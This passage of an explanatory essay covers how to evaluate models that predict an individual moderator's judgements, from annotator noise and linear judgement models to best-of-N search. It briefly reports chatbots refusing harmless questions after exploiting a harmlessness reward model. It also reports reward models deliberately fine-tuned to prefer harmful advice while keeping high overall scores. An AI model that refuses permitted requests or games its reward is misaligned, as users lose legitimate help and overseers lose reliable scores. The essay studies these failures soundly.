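where p is the share of "remove" among the answers given. This recovers the original 70/30 split.

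Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not, using about 100,000 repeated labels to estimate flip rates. They then tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's label, and so scores perfectly on an ordinary test. Scored against the estimated primary labels of individuals, it had a precision of 0.77, meaning that 77% of those labels on the comments it flagged were "toxic". Its recall was 0.49, so about half of all "toxic" primary labels were on comments it did not flag. These shortfalls come from disagreement that remains after the correction for noise, and a predictor that gives everyone the same answer cannot remove them. The same kind of classifier had 91% accuracy on a standard image-recognition dataset, by contrast.

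The correction is only partial. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 occasions when an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so that they could take the most frequent answer as the primary label. It brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the accuracy calculated from those labels.

For datasets without repeated labels, they estimated flip rates with a method from recommender systems, which predicts a person's labels from those of people who label similarly. They acknowledge that it is poor at predicting views that are stable but peculiar to one person. In a dataset of adult-content ratings that allowed both estimates, the flip rate was 5.4% from repeated labels but 22.6% from the recommender method. Anyone who relied on the higher figure could dismiss as noise much of what a personalised predictor should learn.

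*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement from noise. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. However, it may treat a person's consistent view as noise if people of the same background do not share it. Repeated judgements from that person would show whether the disagreement is consistent or noise.

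### Choosing cases that can reveal personalisation

When all moderators hold the same settled view of a comment, a model that matches one of them would match the others just as often. Such comments cannot show whether the model has learned anything about her in particular. If a share m of moderators hold the majority view and everyone gives their settled answer with probability q, the most that knowledge of individuals can add to agreement is

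q − [mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)] = (1 − m)(2q − 1)

This is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points, for the comment in the example, and zero for a comment on which everyone has the same settled view.

Most comments on a forum are probably of the second kind. Suppose one comment in five splits moderators 70/30 and they all agree on the rest. Perfect knowledge of each moderator would raise agreement from 85.2% to 90%. On 60 comments, that is about three more matches, too few to distinguish from luck. If all 60 comments split the moderators 70/30, the expected gain would be about 14 matches.

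A researcher testing for personalisation should therefore include many contested comments and choose them by how the moderator's colleagues voted. If the researcher instead chose only comments on which the moderator departed from the majority, a model could get a perfect score by always predicting the opposite of the majority verdict.

Choosing the comments on which her verdict differs from the majority's also selects her slips, the verdicts that don't match her settled view. Suppose her settled view differs from the majority's on 10% of comments, and she gives her settled answer 90% of the time. Her verdict will differ from the majority's on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of comments, and half of these verdicts will be slips. A predictor that always gave her settled view would therefore match only half of her verdicts on the chosen comments. To correct for this, she can judge those comments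 again, and the model can be scored against her new verdicts. The same predictor would then be right 90% of the time, and one that always gave the majority view would be right 50% of the time.

A model will usually score lower on contested comments than on ordinary ones, and its score on contested comments poorly estimates how often it would be right in daily use. The researcher still needs a random sample to estimate that.

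People who often disagree with others are also harder to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues trained 15 algorithms on their 46 datasets and compared the errors for different annotators within each dataset. They measured disagreement by how often an annotator's label differed from other people's labels on the same text. Squared error was 0.025 higher for each standard deviation increase in disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference.

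Some of the algorithms predict simple averages, which are bound to fit unusual annotators poorly, but the result held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out. The result does not show that these annotators have unusual views, since careless people also disagree with others more often, and no algorithm can predict their slips. For a forum, the practical risk is that a good average score hides poor predictions for the moderators who disagree most with their colleagues.

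### A competition to predict individual annotators

LeWiDi-2025 (short for "Learning With Disagreements"), a competition organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, is a useful test of how well current methods predict individuals' judgements. Its test items were absent from the training data, so no team could use other people's labels for them. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner, which relied on each annotator's earlier labels.

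The measure for the irony and inference tasks was the share of wrong labels. The measure for the two rating-scale tasks was the average distance between prediction and answer, divided by the range of the scale. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| What the annotators judged | Annotators | Random labels | Most frequent label | Sorensen and Choi | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
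| Whether a reply on social media is ironic | 506 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

On irony, the winner was right 71.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for always predicting the most frequent label. It was the only entry that did significantly better than this baseline. The gains on the other tasks were larger, but each of the two tasks with four annotators had only 50 test items. The annotators in those two tasks wrote explanations of their labels, and the leading systems used these explanations. The organisers' report does not specify whether the systems had the explanations for the test items, which could have revealed the labels.

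The two baselines, random labels and the most frequent label, are also weak. The most frequent label can lie at one end of a scale, where it does badly on a distance measure. On the question pairs, it scored hardly better than random labels. Always predicting the median answer would have been a harder baseline to beat. Neither of the two baselines uses the text, so a system can beat both by learning what people in general find ironic or sarcastic.

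Sorensen and Choi ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating what their model learned about individuals. With only one of the annotator's earlier labels in the prompt, the error was 0.305 on irony and 0.185 on sarcasm. With about 16 labels for irony and 29 for sarcasm, it fell to 0.289 and 0.156. The extra labels account for more than half of the small gain over predicting the most frequent label on irony, and about a third of the gain on sarcasm. Some of this improvement could still come from seeing more examples of the task, although the model had already trained on each dataset and probably had little left to learn about the task. Giving the model another annotator's labels would test this.

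The runner-up team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), prompted language models with ten of each annotator's earlier labels and inspected some of the predictions by hand. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, they report that the models often predicted that all annotators would agree on an item that seemed straightforward but divided them. One such item was an exchange in which someone recalls the days when a few small coins would last a whole day, and the reply is "How old are you?" Over half of the annotators considered the reply ironic.

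The models were better at copying annotators' rating habits. One of the four people who compared questions used the rating 0 much more often than the others, giving it to most pairs of questions that did not contradict each other, even unrelated ones. The models tended to do the same when predicting this annotator's ratings, and never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. A model can gain accuracy by copying such a habit even if it cannot predict how the annotator would judge the meaning of a particular pair.

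## Matching a person's verdicts without matching their reasons

Copying a person's rating habits is only one way to match their verdicts without judging as they do. Psychologists ran into a general version of this problem in the 1950s, when they fitted equations to clinicians' judgements. The equations often predicted those judgements very well, but this didn't show that they described how clinicians think.

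### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued against that reading. He had judges rate people from a short list of numbers, such as test scores, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to each judge's ratings. Even if a formula predicted every rating perfectly, he argued, nobody could conclude that it was the judge's mental process, because a different formula might predict the ratings equally well. In his example, a judge sees two scores, X and Y, and gives ratings that fit

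J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so for positive scores the formula J = X + Y makes identical predictions with a single addition instead of squaring, multiplying and taking a root. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which calculation the judge did, if either.

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who determines only their composition will describe them identically, although optical tests show that their crystal structures differ. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of aragonite. A paramorphic model of a judge is like the chemist's description because it accounts for some properties of the judgements without identifying their underlying structure.

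The same holds for any predictor of the moderator's verdicts, whether a regression or a language model. Models of very different form often predict one person about equally well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, found this for choices about kidney patients, where a dozen kinds of model each averaged between 83% and 90% agreement.

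### What a fitted weight shows

Suppose a judge estimates pupils' intelligence from a sheet with each pupil's school rating and the father's IQ, and ignores the father's IQ. Hoffman asked whether it could still appear to matter, because the two are correlated. Take the simplest case, where the judge's estimates follow the school rating exactly and the school rating correlates at 0.7 with the father's IQ. The estimates then also correlate at 0.7 with the father's IQ, which looks like heavy reliance on it. But in a regression that includes both, the weight on the father's IQ is

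(r_JF − r_JS × r_SF) / (1 − r_SF²) = (0.7 − 1 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.49) = 0

where J is the judge's estimate, S the school rating and F the father's IQ. Hoffman concluded that the plain correlation misleads here and the regression does not.

This protection depends on the regression including the information the judge used. If the researcher leaves out the school rating, the father's IQ gets a weight of 0.7 and accounts for 49% of the variance in the estimates. Even a slightly inaccurate record of the school rating, one that correlates at 0.89 with the figure the judge saw, gives the father's IQ a weight of 0.23. Researchers who model real judgements usually have missing or inaccurate records of what the judge used. For example, the moderator may react to a contemptuous tone that none of the recorded features captures. Contemptuous comments attract reports from users, so the regression will put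 weight on the number of reports, even though she never looks at it.

A feature can get a large weight even when it has no correlation with the judgements. In a textbook example Hoffman uses, the first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements, the second has a correlation of 0, and the two features have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. The regression weights are 0.80 and −0.57. The second feature improves the prediction by cancelling a part of the first that is unrelated to the judgements, and it would do so even if the judge had never seen it. To avoid this, Hoffman multiplied each weight by the feature's own correlation with the judgements and divided by the total variance explained. The results add up to 1, and in this example they are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

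He also compared the fitted weights with the judges' own accounts of how they weighed the information. Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much each had counted. For one judge, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the ratings, about as high as the judge's own consistency allowed, yet the judge's points differed clearly from the formula's weights on three of the nine items. The formula fitted the other judge less well, at 0.83, but its weights were close to the points that judge assigned. A formula's accuracy in predicting a person's judgements doesn't show how well it matches the person's own account of them.

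In a third case, a psychologist rated people's sociability and described elaborate rules for the ratings, in which some test scores counted only when two of them were extreme together. Hoffman built a formula from that description, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he warned against generalising from one psychologist.

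### A model that is more accurate than its judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a formula could do the judge's task better than the judge. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

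The typical judge's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions at 0.31. To explain the difference, Goldberg used the lens model equation, whose name comes from the idea that a judge sees the patient only through the test scores, as if through a lens:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

| Term | What it measures | Typical judge |
|---|---|---|
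| r_a | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the diagnoses | 0.28 |
| R_e | Correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that best predicts them | 0.46 |
| R_s | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of these two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings | 0.08 |

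The first part of the equation is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing the scores, which is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241. The second part is the accuracy from anything else the judge does, such as spotting a telling combination of scores, and it adds 0.046. The total differs slightly from 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages.

The model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so R_s becomes 1 and the second part disappears. Its correlation with the diagnoses is G × R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Replacing the judge with the model therefore gains G × R_e × (1 − R_s) = 0.072 and loses the second part, which was 0.046. Most of what the judges did beyond weighing the scores was useless for diagnosis, presumably because much of it came from fatigue, distraction and boredom, but some of it helped. Among 181 patients from one source, the part that helped was larger than the gain, and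 the typical judge did better than the model, at 0.20 against 0.13.

Over all the patients, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than their judges. To check that this did not depend on testing each model on the profiles used to build it, Goldberg built the models on half of the profiles and compared them with the judges on the other half. There, 86% of the models were still more accurate. With only 86 profiles to build on and 775 to test on, 72% were more accurate, by an average of 0.02 in the correlation. These margins are small, but Goldberg built each model only from the judgements of the person it was compared with.

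Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes noise. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the predictions of a model fitted to them correlated at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost some of the valid information in the ratings.

Later research supports this. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks, such as predicting share prices, students' grades and violence among psychiatric patients. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in the correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts.

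### Disagreement that is not error

The typical model in Goldberg's study correlated at only 0.77 with the judge it was modelling. A test of how well it predicted the judge would count the whole shortfall as error. But the model's departures from the judge made it slightly more accurate than the judge about the diagnoses, which the judge was trying to get right.

R_s falls below 1 when judges are inconsistent, but also when they consistently do something that a weighted sum cannot represent. It also depends on how the researcher codes the information. In a study of loan officers predicting bankruptcies, most officers at first predicted more accurately than the models of their judgements. After Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled.

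Psychologists can settle such questions for diagnosis because they can check the judge against a separate diagnosis. The hospitals had diagnosed the 861 patients independently of the 29 psychologists, using more information than a test profile contains. Those diagnoses could also be wrong, but everyone involved agreed on what a rating was supposed to predict.

Some of the moderator's decisions have a standard of this kind. If the forum bans posting people's home addresses, whether a comment contains one is a matter of fact, and a model that catches one she overlooked is right by her own standards. There may be no such standard for whether a joke is too cruel to leave up. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers that are independent of what anyone thinks, and those who believe they do have no agreed way to determine them. The forum could check her decisions against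 the majority view of her colleagues, but that would treat any value she does not share with them as a mistake. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, only four tasks used another person's judgement as the standard, and the average gain on those tasks was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25.

The idea of removing noise still makes sense without an outside standard if the model's predictions are compared with the person's own settled view. If she judges the disputed comments again and her new verdicts usually match the model's predictions, most of the disagreements were slips.

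### Random weights

Goldberg's explanation assumes that the formula has captured the judge's strategy and left out the lapses. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the same explanation in 1971 but withdrew it a year later. His *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) describes the check that changed his mind. He arranged each feature so that higher values pointed to a higher outcome, drew the size of every weight at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of several prediction tasks. The table, from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), shows average correlations with the true outcome.

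| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value assigned to a drawn ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

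Equal weights did better than the judge's own weights in all five tasks, while random weights did better in three and worse in two. Using relevant features consistently and counting them in the right direction was enough for the models to succeed, so their success did not depend on having extracted the judges' particular priorities.

The last row also shows that a weighted sum can fit a more complicated process very closely. The experimenters had set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the three correlated at 0.97 with those values. The psychologist whose elaborate rules Hoffman tested may therefore have been following something like them after all. Dawes concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because data fit them too easily.

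Predictions change little with the weights because different weighted sums of the same features tend to be correlated. Suppose the moderator scores each comment by adding twice its hostility to its vulgarity, while a model adds its hostility to twice its vulgarity. If the two features have equal spread and are uncorrelated, her scores and the model's correlate at 0.80. On most forums, hostile comments are probably often vulgar too. If hostility and vulgarity correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93. In that case, if the scores are normally distributed and she and the model each remove the highest-scoring half of the comments, they make the same decision on 88% of the comments.

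With agreement that high and some noise in her verdicts, the researcher would have little reason to suspect that the model had reversed her priorities. A good score is evidence that the model uses relevant features in the right direction, but it is much weaker evidence of how much weight she gives each one.

Weights sometimes matter. In Goldberg's data, a regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 on new cases, well above the 0.34 for equal weights. The random models also depended on someone who knew which direction each feature should count in. Dawes scored them against outcomes, so his table does not show how well random weights would predict the judges themselves, although the argument about overlapping sums applies to predicting either one.

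The dispute has returned with language models. Centaur, one of the models in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, was trained on over 10 million human choices from more than 160 experiments. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) notes that it often predicts choices better than specialised psychological models. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, so it is a model of behaviour without cognition. Hoffman would have accepted that description but not seen it as a fault, because he held that a formula that predicts well and leads to further testable predictions is explanation enough for science, whether or not it resembles anything in the judge's mind.

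### Tests that bear on reasons

The most direct test is to change one feature of a case and nothing else. To find out whether swearing matters to the moderator, a researcher can take 50 comments, make a second version of each without the swear words, and have both her and the model judge all 100, with the two versions of each comment far apart in the order. If the model's verdicts change when the swear words are removed and hers do not, the model is using a feature she ignores, however well the two agree on ordinary comments.

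Her inconsistency complicates the comparison. If she gives her usual verdict 90% of the time, her verdicts will differ on about nine of the 50 pairs even if swearing has no effect on them. If removing the swearing changes her usual verdict on 30% of the comments, her verdicts will differ on about 37% of the pairs, or 19. The researcher therefore needs to estimate how often she agrees with herself. Deleting a swear word may also make a comment less hostile, so the edits need care. And varying a feature in one setting can miss its effect if the feature matters only in combination with another. For example, a slur may matter to her only if it is aimed at another user.

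Another approach is to choose cases that have one feature without another that usually accompanies it. This table continues the example of the model with reversed priorities, under the same assumptions.

| Correlation between hostility and vulgarity | Correlation between the two scores | Agreement on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

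On a set of mostly politely worded attacks and friendly swearing, the reversed model does no better than chance. A model with the right priorities would still match all of the person's verdicts except slips. A random sample of the forum's comments contains few comments of either kind, so ordinary held-out tests rarely reveal the difference between the two models.

The researcher can also ask the moderator what matters to her and compare her answer with the model's weights. Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report what matters to them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that weights obtained in different ways, such as from people's statements and from their choices, have typically correlated at between 0.40 and 0.70.

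Morris, Carlson and colleagues got higher figures with a stricter method in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, whose nine attributes varied from one choice to the next. They then rated how much each attribute had counted. For each person, the researchers correlated these ratings with the weights that best fitted the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, but the averages fell only slightly when these participants were excluded.

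Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to infer the weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were 0.17 lower than the choosers' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People's accounts of their reasons therefore seem to contain information that an observer can't easily infer from their choices, which is a reason to ask the moderator about her reasons as well as collect her verdicts. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% identified the method that best fitted their choices. Choosing a home from a list of nine attributes is also a more clearly defined task than judging an insult.

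If her stated weights differ from the model's, the model may be wrong, she may be wrong, or the data may not determine the weights. To check for the last possibility, the researcher can refit the model on different halves of her decisions. If the weights change a lot while the predictions hardly change, comparing the weights with her account will not reveal much.

Researchers can compare the reasons a language model gives for a verdict with a person's reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' explanations for preferring one of two chatbot answers into separate points, and measured what share of those points a model also gave. In one example, the task was to write adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that the expert preferred. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the rejected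 adverts were too long and left out the product's name. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead cited the preferred answer's emoji and its statement that it was within the limit.

When one model was trained on verdicts alone, the share of experts' reasons that it gave fell from 25% to 21%. The share rose to 37% when training also rewarded matching reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct verdicts with flawed critiques 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% of the time. Both models are now old. These studies compare models with expert annotators in general, but the same comparison would work for one person who explains her decisions. However, a model's stated reasons may only justify a verdict it reached in some other way, so they are weaker evidence than how its verdict changes when a feature of the case changes.

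### When the verdict is enough

For many uses, it does not matter why the model agrees with the person. The forum might use its model of the moderator to put the comments she would probably remove at the top of her queue, where she still reads them and decides. A model that gets the order right by counting user reports saves her as much time as one that does so by detecting contempt. Cousins and colleagues similarly suggest that accurate prediction may be enough for online recommendations, but that medicine and criminal sentencing need models closer to how people decide.

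The argument holds as long as the cases stay like those in the test, someone catches the serious mistakes, and nobody needs the reason. Even a developer who cares only about verdicts may do better by training on reasons. In the study of experts' explanations, training on explanations raised a model's average accuracy on two other benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%, although both benchmarks score only the verdict.

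The argument fails when the reason is part of the decision. A user whose comment the forum removes may be entitled to know which rule it broke, and to appeal. If the model flagged the comment because it came from a new account, a notice citing the rule on insults would give a false reason, even if the comment was insulting and the moderator would have removed it too. The moderator might also agree with every removal in the test but refuse to let the model decide on her behalf because it matches her verdicts partly by treating a regional dialect as a sign of hostility.

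## Whether agreement carries over to new kinds of case and to systems that act on the predictions

Even if a forum needs only the moderator's verdicts and not her reasons, the model has to match her on future comments, which may differ from the 60 in the test. A held-out score is an average over the sampled cases, so it estimates agreement on new cases of the same kinds in the same proportions. It is much weaker evidence about other cases, especially those a system selects because the model rates them highly.

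### A new kind of comment

Suppose a researcher builds two models of the moderator, and each matches 45 of her 60 held-out verdicts. The first relies mainly on insulting words, and the second on whether a comment attacks another user. On this forum the two features usually occur together, so the test can't distinguish the models. The forum then opens a support board for people who have been harassed. Many of their comments quote the insults they received, and the moderator keeps nearly all of these comments.

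| Comments on the support board | Number | First model matches her | Second model matches her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those on the old boards | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Quoting an insult | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 49 | 81 |

Two models with the same test score are now 32 percentage points apart. On a different board, the first model could do better than the second. Where users discuss politicians, most insults are aimed at people who are not on the forum. If the moderator removes those insults too, the second model will miss many of them.

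A researcher who knows what a new board will contain can estimate agreement there as

agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where each w is the share of one kind of comment and each a is the model's agreement with her on that kind. This only works for kinds that the test includes, and the 60 comments from the old boards include no quoted insults. Collecting even 20 of her verdicts from the support board would help a lot, because about eight of them would concern quoted insults, where these two models nearly always differ.

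### Rare comments with high stakes

Some kinds of comment are too rare to affect the average much, even when the test includes them. Suppose five comments in every 1,000 contain a credible threat of violence. One model matches the moderator on 75% of ordinary comments but misses every threat, while another matches her on 74% of ordinary comments and catches every threat. The first model has the higher overall agreement, 74.6% compared with 74.1%. If the forum considers a missed threat as bad as 100 ordinary mistakes, the first model makes the equivalent of 749 ordinary mistakes per 1,000 comments, and the second makes 259.

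A random sample of 60 comments would contain no threats 74% of the time, so the researcher has to collect threats deliberately and report the score on them separately. A model that catches all 60 threats in a test could still miss up to about 5% of threats in general, at the 95% confidence level.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives an extreme example of a good overall score hiding a serious fault. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful advice. Two altered versions of a Llama-based model then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of test pairs on subjects outside that training. Their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and were still higher than that of an unaltered Qwen-based reward model. Anyone choosing among these models by overall score would have chosen a harmful one. The researchers caused this fault on purpose, so the result doesn't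 show how often such faults arise by accident.

### Picking the option with the highest score

So far the model has only scored comments that users happened to write. Many systems instead generate options and use a model's predictions to choose among them. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted score.

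Suppose the forum sends a notice to everyone whose comment it removes. A chatbot writes several drafts, a model predicts how the moderator would rate each from 0 to 10, and the system sends the draft with the highest predicted rating. The model overrates 2% of drafts. The chance that at least one of N drafts is overrated is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 87% for 100 drafts.

Suppose the model predicts her rating exactly for 98% of the draft notices, and those ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model gives the remaining 2% a 10, but she would give them a 2, perhaps because they cite a rule that does not exist.

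| Drafts to choose from | Chance of at least one overrated draft | Average predicted rating of the chosen draft | Average rating she would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 18% | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 45% | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 87% | 9.7 | 2.7 |

Searching over a few drafts improves the notices. With 30 drafts they are slightly worse than a draft taken at random, and with 100 they are much worse, even though the predicted rating keeps rising. This model rates 98% of drafts correctly, far more than any personalised predictor described so far, but the search removes that advantage because the overrated drafts always rank highest.

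Milder errors do less damage. If predictions and ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of r, the draft with the highest predicted rating out of 100 is on average r × 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical draft. With r = 0.3, the gain is 0.75 standard deviations out of a possible 2.51, and it keeps growing with the number of drafts. The harm in the table comes from a few large errors at the top of the scale, and we can't learn much about those from an average error or a correlation.

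Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher, can exploit the same kind of error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes chatbots trained with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When harmlessness counted most, the chatbots refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a separate reward model not used in training gave them low scores.

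Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second reward model in this way in a 2023 study of best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two models' scores measures how far the chatbot is exploiting quirks of the first model. For a model of one person, that person's own judgements of the chosen answers would be a better reference than a second model, which may have quirks of its own.

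### When a low average error is enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how the average error on ordinary answers limits the error on answers chosen from N candidates. A held-out test estimates ε², the average squared error of the predicted scores on answers the chatbot writes normally. Choosing one of N answers makes any particular answer at most N times as likely to come out as in a single draw, so the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most N × ε², and the average size of the error is at most √(N × ε²).

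In the notices example, ε is 1.13 points. The limit on the average error is 2.5 points for five drafts and 11.3 points for 100, which is more than the whole scale.

A larger set is also more likely to contain a good answer, so the full result has two parts. Leaving out constant factors, and provided N is large enough relative to C, the chosen answer falls short of a good one by at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

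where R is the top of the scale and C measures coverage, or how readily the chatbot produces good answers. If the good answers make up one in 20 of those it writes, C is 20. The first part shrinks as N grows and the second part increases. Huang and colleagues also proved that the second part can't be removed by a cleverer analysis of best-of-N, because in some cases the loss really does grow in this way. A low average error therefore does not guarantee good choices if the search is large enough.

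It does help, provided the chatbot produces good answers reasonably often and N is large enough to include one but not much larger. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02, and no answer is more than ten times as likely under the ideal way of answering as from the chatbot. The right N is then about 40 and the shortfall about 0.13, again leaving out constants. Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know when N has become too large for a given question.

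### Benchmarks for personalised reward models

The main purpose of a personalised reward model is to guide this kind of search, so the important question is whether predicting a user's choices more accurately also leads to better answers for that user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that models of individuals are more exposed to exploitable errors than general reward models, because they learn from little feedback on a narrow range of topics.

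In Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, a language model instructed to avoid the user's criteria wrote the rejected answers. Human raters, who were not the users, gave the preferred answers average scores of at least 4.84 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the rejected ones at most 1.49. They also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9, so a model may be able to partly identify the preferred answer from general quality.

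Gemini 3 Flash had the benchmark's best score without any information about the user, 75.9%. When it was given the user's criteria, it scored about 98% or 99%. The pairs are therefore easy to judge for anyone who knows what the user wants. Simply adding the user's earlier questions made general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

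Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small chatbot, and separately to train that chatbot with reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the resulting answers against each user's criteria. The table gives averages over the three subject areas, with the quality scores out of 100. The untrained chatbot scored 13.6.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Quality, best of 16 | Quality after reinforcement learning |
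|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8% | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The most accurate model led to the best answers, but the least accurate one came a close second with both methods. The rank correlation between accuracy and quality is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, and it is stronger than for two earlier benchmarks. But with six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends heavily on the smallest InternLM2, without which the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Six models are too few to show whether accuracy predicts quality here.

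The reward models in this comparison had no information about the users either. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested methods that do fit a reward model to each user. In one of their datasets, the user is a researcher, the question is the abstract of one of the researcher's papers, and the preferred answer is the title the researcher gave it. The rejected answer is another researcher's title for a similar paper. They used each reward model to guide a chatbot word by word as it wrote a title, and measured how many words that title shared with the researcher's own.

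When three reward models with accuracies of 65.6%, 67.3% and 85.0% guided the largest chatbot, its titles had almost identical scores for overlap with the real titles, between 45.9 and 46.0. Putting a few of the researcher's earlier abstracts and titles in the prompt, with no reward model, gave 48.9. Two of the general reward models scored nearly every guided title higher than the unguided one. One of them did so at least 99.8% of the time, although its guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real titles than the unguided ones did.

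Word overlap is a crude measure, since an author might have been happy with many other titles. The reward models were also small, and guiding each word is harder than choosing between finished answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using reward models to guide each word than against using them to choose from a set of answers.

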